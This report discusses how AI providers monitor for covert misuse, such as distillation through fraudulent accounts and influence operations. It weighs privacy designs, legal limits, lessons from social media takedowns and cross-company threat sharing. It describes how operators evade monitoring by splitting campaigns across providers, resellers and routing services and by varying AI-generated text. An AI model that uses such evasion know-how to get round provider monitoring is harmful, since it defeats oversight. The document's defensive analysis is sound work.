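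Another option is to keep the text locked until an aggregate alert justifies opening it. Staff then can't browse conversations out of curiosity, and most users' text remains unread. But small campaigns may never trigger an alert, and investigators can't open conversations on a hunch.

Sealed hardware, or a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that runs a program on data the machine's owner can't read. It can prove to customers which program it is running. In principle, such a program could compare conversations from many customers and release only an alert, so it might detect as much as an ordinary monitor that follows the same rules. But staff couldn't explore the data for new kinds of misuse and would find it harder to work out why an alert was wrong. Customers would also have to trust that the hardware has no exploitable flaws.

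| Design | What the provider gives up | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | All conversation text | Split tasks on accounts with no shared details |
| 30-day retention | Older text | Campaigns whose parts arrive further apart |
| Differential privacy, with ε = 0.1 per account | Precise results about small groups | Most campaigns of up to about 30 accounts |
| Access only after an aggregate alert | Free exploration of conversations | Campaigns too small to cause an alert |
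| Storage held by each customer | Direct access to text, and perhaps comparison between customers | Campaigns spread across customers, if it can't compare them |
| Sealed hardware | Staff access to the underlying data | Misuse that the program's designers didn't anticipate |

These designs can be combined. A provider might keep metadata for a year and text for 30 days, and let staff read the text only after an alert. It would lose little of its ability to find a distillation campaign with thousands of accounts. It would lose more of its ability to find small tasks split across accounts, but those are hard to detect even with full access, so it would be difficult to justify storing everyone's text for longer to catch them.

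### What the law permits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for any use of personal data. For misuse monitoring, the most likely ground is "legitimate interests", which requires the provider to weigh its purpose against the effects on users. Fraud prevention counts as a legitimate interest under the regulation, but only where the processing is strictly necessary. A provider that stores everyone's conversations should therefore be able to explain why storing only metadata, or keeping the conversations for less time, wouldn't be enough.

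Conversations about health, religion or politics face stricter rules, and a legitimate interest alone doesn't justify processing such information. This complicates monitoring for political influence operations, because the monitor also has to process the views of genuine campaigners.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing an AI account may not always have such an effect, but it could for someone whose work depends on it. A human reviewer with the authority to overturn a ban reduces both the legal risk and the number of mistaken bans.

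Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR. Anthropic's threat model uses three tests for anonymity from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Data passes if nobody can single out a person's record, link it to information held elsewhere or infer something specific about that person. Clio's published summaries may pass these tests, but the safety version of Clio can't, because linking results to accounts is part of its purpose.

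US rules depend more on the kind of data and on what a company has promised. The federal law HIPAA covers health records, for example, and the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice. Privacy policies and contracts therefore matter a lot. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's policy says it uses personal data, including prompts, to "prevent fraud, illegal activity, or misuse".

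US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and a contract can't override that duty. OpenAI therefore keeps images that its systems flag as possible abuse material and has people review them, even for customers with zero data retention.

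## What did social media platforms learn from removing coordinated fake accounts?

Social media companies have spent years looking for networks of accounts with a hidden operator, and have published far more about this work than AI companies have. Russian interference in the 2016 US election forced them to address the problem. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in Saint Petersburg, had posed as Americans on Facebook, Twitter and other services. At the time, the platforms generally had no clear rule against such operations and no team in charge of preventing them, as François and douek (2021) recount in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*.

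In April 2018, Facebook removed a group of accounts solely because Russia's Internet Research Agency controlled them. That July it began to enforce a broader ban on "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", meaning networks of accounts that mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Under this rule, Facebook could remove a network without knowing who ran it. Companies then published regular reports, but each chose its own term for the behaviour and level of detail.

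| Platform | Term | What it published | Campaigns disclosed by August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Facebook | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | Descriptions, account totals and some sample posts | 157 |
| Google | Coordinated influence operation campaigns | A sentence or two per campaign | 65 |
| Twitter | Information operations | An archive of accounts and posts, for state-linked operations only | 38 |
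| Reddit | Suspected manipulation | Occasional findings and lists of usernames | 3 |

Meta, which owns Facebook, moved from monthly to quarterly reports and now publishes them every six months. Google was still publishing its short bulletins in 2025. TikTok was using Facebook's term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" by 2021 but didn't define it, and in 2024 it started its own series of reports on covert operations. X, formerly Twitter, announced its largest known case of 2026 in a post that left out most of the evidence.

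### Judging what accounts do

Camille François, then at the network analysis company Graphika, divided online deception into three parts in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019). The actor is whoever knowingly runs the campaign and hides their identity. The behaviour is the techniques, such as using bots or paid commenters, that make a few people look like many. The content is what the accounts post.

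In September 2014, for example, Twitter accounts spread news of a chemical accident in Louisiana. Officials soon recognised the content as a hoax. It became clear only later that the accounts had behaved deceptively, working together to simulate a local panic. Platforms and the US government took several more years to name the actor, the Internet Research Agency (IRA). Anyone can judge a post's content, but platforms have much better evidence than outsiders about behaviour and actors. François thinks this is why regulators have concentrated on content.

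A rule about behaviour lets a platform act even when every post is lawful. In 2026, a Russian network that tried to influence Armenia's election repeatedly promoted genuine news articles that suited its aims, according to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). No rule about content could have justified removing links to real articles, but Meta was able to remove the network because its operators had used false identities.

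The same rule can apply to both sides of a dispute. Facebook removed a network, run by people associated with the French military, that had criticised Russian efforts in Mali and the Central African Republic. The French government had been sending Facebook evidence about Russia's campaigns in Africa. François and douek use the case to warn that governments may exploit a vague rule against their rivals, although here Facebook also enforced the rule against the side that had supplied the evidence.

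AI providers can follow this approach with resellers. Anthropic can close accounts opened with false identities and stolen cards without proving that any customer's question was harmful. But Facebook punishes accounts for deceiving other users, and an account on an AI service has no other users to deceive. Someone who signs up to ChatGPT under a false name misleads only OpenAI, perhaps to keep a medical question private. To justify closing an account, the provider therefore needs a breach of its own terms or evidence of what the operator plans to do with the answers.

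The requests sent to an AI provider may contain that evidence, so content is more useful to the provider than to a social platform. Facebook sees the 2,000 finished comments that the 200 fake residents post about the road, while the AI provider sees the instruction to write ten comments "in the voice of a local resident", which is suspicious when 200 accounts send it. To detect that pattern, the provider has to compare private conversations, whereas Facebook's evidence is largely public.

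### When the people are real

Platforms found it much harder to say what counted as coordinated or inauthentic. The legal scholar evelyn douek criticised the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in Slate in July 2020. "Coordination and authenticity are not binary states but matters of degree," she wrote, as reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020). She expected all kinds of people to exploit the ambiguity.

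Ordinary political campaigns ask supporters to post the same message, and fans coordinate too. Coda Story reported that in June 2020, K-pop fans and TikTok users claimed to have registered for hundreds of thousands of tickets to a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they didn't plan to attend. This was coordinated and misleading, but it didn't depend on fake social media accounts.

Three months later, Facebook and Twitter removed accounts associated with Turning Point Action, a conservative youth group, after the Washington Post revealed that their comments were part of an organised effort. McGregor (2020), in *What Even Is 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior' on Platforms?*, noted that supporters had coordinated their posts before. Facebook listed a campaign linked to the group's parent organisation as coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Twitter left the campaign out of its archive because no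 state was involved, and Google never listed it. Spamouflage, a large Chinese operation known for crude, high-volume posting, appeared in Google's and Twitter's disclosures but not in Facebook's.

Facebook responded to this kind of criticism in two ways. In October 2020, *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Gleicher, 2020) acknowledged grey areas and gave examples of deceptive behaviour that did not break the main rule. Facebook said more such reports would follow, but none had appeared a year later. According to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, Facebook also explained that the rule requires fake accounts that mislead users because real people sometimes pass on an operation's posts without knowing where they came from.

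This makes the rule clearer, but it doesn't protect real people who have joined something a fake account started. On 31 July 2018, Facebook removed 32 Pages and accounts with more than 290,000 followers. *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (Gleicher, 2018) describes how investigators found them. An IRA account had once shared an event hosted by a Page called "Resisters", and another IRA account had been one of the Page's administrators for seven minutes. Facebook used these two links to find the rest of the network.

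"Resisters" had also created an event page for a protest against a white nationalist rally in Washington. Five legitimate Pages had agreed to co-host it, about 2,600 people were interested and more than 600 said they would attend. Facebook disabled the event page along with the network. According to CBS News, Andrew Batcher, an organiser of the protest, said that real people had taken control of the page by then.

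Facebook emailed the activists about the removal, but several thought the message looked like spam or an attempt to steal their passwords, HuffPost reported. The company also offered to promote a replacement page, which soon had more than 1,500 people attending or interested. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that users should be able to challenge such a removal before it happens. Facebook could instead have removed the fake administrators and left the event to the five real groups.

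An AI provider faces a similar choice when it closes a reseller's accounts, since some customers, like Moonshot's Kimi users, may not know they are using a reseller. These customers lose less than the protesters did, because they can ask their questions elsewhere. A mistaken ban on a whole company is closer to the Washington case, and the vagueness of the rule also matters in such a ban. The Argentine company Belo couldn't show that it had followed a rule that Anthropic hadn't named.

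Providers could avoid part of the dispute by basing their rules on checkable facts, such as whether someone resold access, used another person's card or opened accounts to get around a limit. A rule against "coordinated activity" alone would be too broad, because it would also cover a school class using the service for the same assignment.

### Removed networks come back

Meta concludes that disrupting threats displaces them but rarely eliminates them. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first exposed in 2022, has survived repeated removals. By late 2024 it was flooding Meta's services with crude political advertisements, most of which Meta says it blocked before anyone saw them. The campaign suddenly stopped in late January 2026. It returned in March with the same methods, aimed at Hungary's election, and by late May was targeting France and Germany again. The organisations behind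 it also set up smaller campaigns with different methods for Armenia, Moldova and the United States.

Operators prepare for removals by holding accounts in reserve. Meta found about 575,000 accounts that someone in Pakistan had mass-produced and left mostly unused, probably so they would look established when needed. X's then head of product said in January that the Chinese government had 5–10 million accounts created before X restricted new sign-ups (Zhang, 2026, *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*).

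These reserves make the number of deleted accounts a poor measure of success. On 27 August 2026, X said it had identified a suspected Chinese network of about 200,000 accounts. Only about 200 of them had posted the material X objected to, which attacked the building of AI data centres in the United States. X gave no figures for their reach and no evidence of the link to China, and it didn't say what the other accounts were doing, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Twitter had suspended a Chinese network of about the same size in 2019. The two numbers don't show whether China's influence on the platform grew or shrank in between.

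Among the networks in Meta's August 2026 report, size and audience were only loosely related. Size here means the total number of Facebook accounts, Pages, Groups and Instagram accounts that Meta removed for each network.

| Network's origin | Main target | Accounts and Pages removed | Followers |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Israel | Several countries, including France and the UK | 1,263 | 32,500 on Pages; 248,000 on Instagram |
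| Ukraine and Bulgaria | Europe and the United States | 88 | 500 on Instagram |
| France and Spain | France and several African countries | 38 | 184,200 on Pages; 5,400 on Instagram |
| Iran | United States | 35 | 79,400 on Instagram |
| Russia | France and other Western countries | 24 | 200 on Pages; 200 on Instagram |

The Iranian network had fewer than half as many accounts as the one from Ukraine and Bulgaria, but about 160 times as many Instagram followers. Follower counts are also an imperfect measure, because some followers may be fake and people can follow an account without believing what it posts.

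A rise in takedowns is also hard to interpret because it could mean more campaigns, better detection or a decision to classify more spam as influence operations. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many campaigns existed. Meta has removed 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China since it began reporting, but these counts leave out any networks it missed.

Some operators want to be caught, because they gain if the platform's announcement makes a weak campaign look powerful. François and douek call this "perception hacking." Around the 2018 US midterm elections, for example, the IRA published a manifesto boasting that it controlled the vote count.

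### Measuring exposure and impact

Prevalence is a better measure for many kinds of harmful content. It is the share of all views that fall on content that breaks the rules, and a platform estimates it from a random sample:

prevalence = views of violating content ÷ all views.

If reviewers check 100,000 views and find that 50 were of violating posts, prevalence is 0.05%. Deleting a million accounts whose posts nobody saw would not change that figure.

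Meta reports the prevalence of problems such as nudity, bullying and violent images. It also estimates in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and that these mistaken removals made up less than one in 1,000 pieces of all content. Both figures describe the same mistakes, but the first matters more to someone whose post was removed.

Prevalence is a poor measure of covert networks because a reviewer can't tell from one sampled post whether a real person wrote it. An AI provider that sampled single conversations would have the same difficulty, so it would have to sample accounts and investigate each one's links to others.

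Impact scales assess one campaign at a time. James Pamment's version of François's scheme, in *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework*, adds "degree" and "effect" to actors, behaviour and content. The Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020 before he joined OpenAI, puts a campaign in one of six categories:

1. It stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond one community on each.
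3. It spreads among several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media repeat it.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a political response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

OpenAI used the scale in its first report on influence operations, in May 2024, and rated none of the five campaigns above category 2. To rate a campaign, OpenAI has to look outside its own service for the published posts and see who responded, because the conversations record only what the operator asked for.

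The scale doesn't suit distillation, which has no audience. The operator benefits from each answer, so the closest equivalent to audience reach is the number of answers obtained before a ban, and a ban is best measured by how many further answers it prevents. Suppose an operator collects a million answers a day. Banning 5,000 accounts prevents 2 million answers if it interrupts the work for two days, while a ban on 500 accounts that also exposes the operator's payment method prevents 10 million if it interrupts the work for ten days. Anthropic publishes the number of exchanges for its main distillation cases, but generally not how long each operator took to return to its earlier volume.

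### What outsiders found

Platforms did better when outsiders could check their work. In 2018, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab used a US indictment of Russian operatives to find a roughly 4,000-member Facebook group that Russian government actors had created. Facebook had disabled the group's administrators a year earlier but left the group in place. Independent researchers also repeatedly exposed parts of Spamouflage, which led several platforms to remove accounts.

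Outsiders also helped correct mistakes about who ran an operation. Twitter first attributed 228 accounts to Russia, then in February 2019 connected them with Venezuela instead. Its head of site integrity credited an independent researcher with noticing the inconsistency.

Checks of this kind can also show that two operations are separate. Antipov (2026), in *Обвинения в коммунизме против лозунгов за вице-президента*, reports that the Atlantic Council's lab found two independent operations working on the same Facebook pages in the Philippines. Anyone who linked accounts by the pages they commented on might have merged the two. Graphika also tested an online claim that strikes on Yandex's data centres had silenced Russian bots, and found no notable decline in activity (*Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*).

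The data became scarcer over time. By October 2021, Twitter had added nothing to its archive for about eight months, although it was still removing state-backed operations. It ended free access to its programming interface in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool journalists and researchers used for tracking public posts, in August 2024. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers some rights to data from large platforms. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

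The loss affects detection research as well as individual cases. Most of the tests of account linking described earlier used Twitter's archive of suspended accounts, and much of that data is now old. The loss also makes new announcements harder to trust. In 2019, Twitter released data on 936 accounts at the core of a Chinese network, but for the 2026 network, outsiders have little evidence beyond X's own statement.

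Outsiders can't stumble on a suspicious cluster of ChatGPT accounts as they can on a cluster of Facebook Pages, because users' conversations with chatbots have never been public. Platforms could release so much about the IRA partly because its accounts were fake, so publishing their posts exposed few real people. An AI company could likewise publish a campaign's prompts if one operator held all the accounts, but it couldn't safely publish those from a reseller's accounts, which also contain unrelated customers' questions. In that case, it could let a few vetted researchers examine the evidence under supervision, or publish only the operator's repeated instructions.

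### Accounts that never need to touch

A fake social media account has to reach people to be useful, and trying to reach them leaves traces. The Israeli network ran clusters of automated accounts that commented on its main accounts to make them look popular, an arrangement its operators called "Mother-Child". Each comment linked two of the network's accounts. A Russian network aimed at Hungary renamed several dormant Pages at the same time, just before it started campaigning.

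Even careful operators on social media need their fake accounts to interact with each other. An Iranian network that targeted Nigeria and South Africa used proxies and clean devices so that its accounts would share as little infrastructure as possible, but the accounts still commented on the network's own posts to simulate popularity. On an AI service, where accounts don't need to interact, the same precautions would have hidden much more.

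AI providers have other evidence to make up for this. They have payment details for paid accounts, while social platforms usually get them only when a network buys advertisements. The French and Spanish network spent about $21,400 on advertisements, but the much larger Israeli one spent only about $100. Requests to an AI can also include plans and drafts that never appear in public, such as the internal reports that exposed a Russian operation on ChatGPT. Providers have neither kind of evidence when a free account makes an ordinary request.

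What AI providers can see may become more important as language models run more of the fake accounts. Meta found that every covert network it described in August 2026 used generative AI. The Russian network in the table, which promoted the International Burke Institute, gave its invented analysts matching photographs, videos, biographies and research articles. The Israeli network connected its accounts to an AI company's API and used it to generate a comment tailored to each post.

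Searching for repeated text misses comments that are worded differently, and a model could also vary when each persona posts and whom it answers. Meta says that behavioural signals, technical evidence and network analysis still work because operators find them hard to disguise completely. It used such signals to find all the networks in its report, but the report, like those of AI companies, doesn't include networks that escaped detection.

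A program that produces varied comments may still send very regular requests, because it has to give the model a persona, a post and an instruction each time. The Bangladeshi operator's unchanging batches show how little some operators vary their requests. The model's provider could therefore notice the operation even if the platform can't recognise its comments, unless the operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers. In the Burke case, Meta found the network after reviewing information from OpenAI.

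## What can be done when a campaign uses several AI companies at once?

OpenAI's information helped Meta find the Burke network because the two companies could see different parts of it. Similarly, when an operator uses models from several AI providers, each provider has some of the evidence and its competitors have the rest.

### Where the other parts of a campaign are

In October 2025, OpenAI used Anthropic's public report on an influence operation to link it to the people behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI reported that Chinese laboratories had copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and had spread the work over several providers so that none of them would see all of it.

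An operator can also reach a single model by several routes. When someone uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or none of it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes Amazon's promise that inputs and outputs "are not shared with any model providers", though Anthropic's most capable models are now an exception. Routing services such as OpenRouter give customers access to many companies' models through one account. Software developers use these services to compare prices and to keep working during an outage. The model's provider may see only the routing service's credentials and network address. The routing service has the records that would identify the customer but no duty to share them.

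The operator may run some of the work on a downloaded model, so that work never reaches a provider. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe alone.

Dividing a campaign among providers also weakens the statistical evidence. Suppose a campaign would raise one provider's weekly count of some kind of request by six standard deviations. If the operator splits it equally among four providers of the same size, each sees an excess of 1.5 standard deviations, which chance produces in about one week in 15. If the four providers add their counts together, the total includes the whole excess but varies twice as much as a single count, so the excess is three standard deviations, which chance produces in about one week in 740. The providers would have to share only weekly totals,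 with no customer details. The calculation assumes that the four counts vary independently, but a news story could raise them all at once.

### What the companies exchange

Companies can share technical indicators, such as the network addresses used in an attack, and account details, such as email addresses. They can also describe behaviour, as OpenAI may have done in the tip that led Anthropic to the Kenyan customer. A description stays useful for longer than an address, which may be out of date within days, but it is harder to check because the company that receives it has to work out which of its users match it.

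The main agreement between the companies belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. All its members, who now also include Amazon and Meta, signed the agreement in March 2025. It is voluntary and covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026):

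- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, with details of the suspected attackers
- model abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their monitoring or planning their response to an incident.

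Distillation through fraudulent accounts fits the second category. The fake residents' campaign against a road wouldn't clearly fit any category, because it doesn't involve an attack on a model or an especially dangerous ability. A company that found such a campaign would probably have to contact the other companies directly. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they share findings with industry partners in this way.

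Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They used this material to write guidance and build tests for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't say how many accounts or campaigns they found as a result.

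Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies had begun using the Forum against distillation by April 2026. Anthropic had already been sending technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. The partners supported some of Anthropic's February findings, which is better evidence that sharing helps to identify an operator than that it helps to find a campaign.

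Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run the largest clouds, so the Forum includes companies that see both kinds of traffic. The Forum doesn't say what they contribute from their cloud businesses. Elon Musk's xAI was not a member when CNAS published its report in June, and CNAS recommends admitting it. CNAS also recommends admitting routing services, which have a reason to cooperate because they depend on access to American models. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other AI developers.

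### Government action on covert distillation

In April 2026, the White House promised in a memo to give AI companies information about foreign distillation campaigns and to help them coordinate their defences. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to identify the laboratories responsible and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. It would also create a confidential channel for companies to report attacks, and allow sanctions.

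In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the companies' activities. The agencies urged model providers, cloud providers and routing services to compare what they observe. They also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful for training. Users had objected to a similar hidden measure in Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5.

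In the autumn, members of both parties also proposed a bill that would have a federal standards agency write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint report that recommends, among other measures, sharing threat information and penalizing those who extract models illicitly.

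Penalties have been slower to arrive. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any laboratory on the Entity List, its export blacklist, over distillation. Even if it did, a provider might still be allowed to serve the listed company because, as CNAS points out, the Commerce Department doesn't treat a model's answers as controlled exports. CNAS therefore wants the president to use emergency economic powers to prohibit the service itself.

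Companies can also go to court. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Customers used that access to make sexual deepfakes. The named defendants lived in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, so enforcing a judgment against all of them would require several countries to cooperate.

### What older sharing schemes had that AI companies lack

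Social media companies share hashes of terrorist images and videos through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. A hash is a short code computed from a file. When one company finds a propaganda video, it adds the hash to a common database, and the others can look for matching files on their own services. This is useful because propagandists post the same video in many places. Sharing a hash is also legally easier than sharing the video, because the hash doesn't contain the footage. Each company can apply its own rules to any match.

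CNAS proposes a similar database for suspicious prompts. It would work against operators as careless as Alibaba's, who added the same instruction to every request. But with an ordinary hash, changing a single word produces a completely different code. Some hashes tolerate small changes, but a model can reword a prompt so thoroughly that even these no longer match.

Cybersecurity companies exchange the addresses, malicious files and methods that attackers use, and two decisions eased their lawyers' concerns about doing so. In 2014, the US competition authorities stated that properly designed sharing shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, because the information is technical and reveals nothing about prices. The following year, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which explicitly allows companies to share threat information with the government and one another. It also limits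 their liability and exempts what they tell the government from public-records requests, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains.

AI companies can't be sure that these protections cover distillation, which misuses a publicly sold service and needs no malware or break-in. The law may also lapse when its temporary extension expires on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul has insisted that a longer renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

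Banks have dealt with a problem closer to a split task. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers divide their money into smaller deposits. Someone who pays $9,000 into each of four banks can deposit $36,000 without triggering a report. But a bank that notices a suspicious pattern must also report it to FinCEN, a unit of the US Treasury, which can connect reports from different banks. The law protects banks from being sued over these suspicion reports and forbids them to tell the customer. Another law lets banks that register with FinCEN share suspicions of money laundering directly with one another.

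No public authority collects reports of suspicious AI use in this way. The comparison is also limited. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is itself a crime, but using four AI services for four parts of a project is legal and common, so a central office for AI reports would receive many reports about people who had done nothing wrong.

### Comparing lists without revealing them

Suppose two providers each have a list of suspicious payment cards. A card on both lists deserves a closer look, but neither company wants to reveal the rest of its list. Exchanging hashes of the card numbers wouldn't keep the lists private, because card numbers are short enough that either company could hash every plausible one and work out which ones are on the other's list.

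Private set intersection solves this problem. The companies turn each card into a number *h* by a public rule, and each company picks a secret power, *a* or *b*. The method relies on the fact that the order of the powers makes no difference:

(*h*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ.

This example uses tiny numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The first company suspects cards 2 and 3, and its secret power is 3. The second suspects cards 3 and 6, and its secret power is 5.

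1. The first company computes 2³ = 8 and 3³ = 27, which leaves 4. It sends 8 and 4.
2. The second computes 3⁵, which leaves 13, and 6⁵, which leaves 2. It sends 13 and 2.
3. Each raises the numbers it has received to its own secret power and sends them back in the same order. The first company's cards have become 16 and 12, and the second's have become 12 and 8.

Both lists now contain 12 in the position for card 3. With numbers this small, either company could work out the other's secret power, but real systems use numbers so large that this isn't feasible. Each company then learns which cards they have in common and the length of the other's list, but nothing else.

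This assumes that both companies submit honest lists. A company could enter all its customers' cards to find out which of them its competitor suspects, so the companies would need to limit the length of the lists and audit them. The Frontier Model Forum says it has a technical system for confidential exchange, but doesn't say whether the system works this way.

The method finds only identical entries, so it misses an operator who pays each provider with a different card, as well as prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. To find those, the companies would have to compare embeddings or patterns of activity. They could do this under encryption too, but it takes much more computing, and they would have to agree on how similar two entries must be to count as a match. Even an exact match may mean little if it is the address of a university or a reseller. And if a laboratory buys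 transcripts from other people, as SenseTime did, its own details never appear on any provider's list.

### When one company's mistake becomes everyone's

The AI companies that a campaign uses are competitors, and competitors can break competition law by exchanging information or agreeing not to serve someone. Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about the law still limits what AI companies share about distillation. The think tank CEI complains that US authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors and didn't replace them. Just Security argues that narrow sharing of security information would probably be lawful, but that company lawyers will remain cautious until the authorities confirm it.

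This concern is stronger for distillation than for malware, because the companies accused of distilling are also commercial rivals. A provider could reduce it by sharing only technical facts and deciding for itself whom to ban. If the members agreed to ban everyone on a common list, that would be much closer to a boycott.

Privacy law is a separate obstacle. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it's unsettled whether that covers sharing across an industry. CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies may share account indicators, network details and hashed prompts, but to exclude ordinary users' personal information from that permission. Private set intersection would help because if only one company suspected a customer, the other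 wouldn't learn who that customer was.

Mistakes are harder to contain when companies act on each other's flags. Suppose the odds that a customer belongs to a campaign are 1 to 1,000, and a flag from one company multiplies them by 50, making them 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. A second company bans the customer solely because of that flag. If a third company counts the flag and the ban as separate evidence, it will multiply by 50 twice and arrive at 2.5 to 1, or 71%, although the ban added no new evidence. The first company might then take the other companies' bans as proof that it was right. To prevent this, companies should say who first raised each flag they share and on what evidence, and those that merely acted on a flag shouldn't add another.

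A ban by every provider also harms the user much more than a ban by one. When Belo lost its Claude accounts for 15 hours, its staff could in principle have used another company's model. If Anthropic had automatically shared its suspicion with every other provider, the staff might have had no other model to use, and an appeal to Anthropic would not have restored their access elsewhere. Users could also be left without an explanation, as in banking, where a customer whose account is closed after a secret report may never find out why.

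Companies should therefore treat shared information as a reason to investigate, and each should need evidence from its own service before it bans anyone. That would sometimes let an operator continue at a second provider for a few more days. If the harm is severe enough to justify acting at once, the provider can refuse the dangerous requests while it investigates. Shared warnings should also expire, and a company that reverses a ban should have to tell everyone who received the original warning. The Forum's published descriptions of its agreement mention neither this duty nor any way for users to learn that a member has shared their details.
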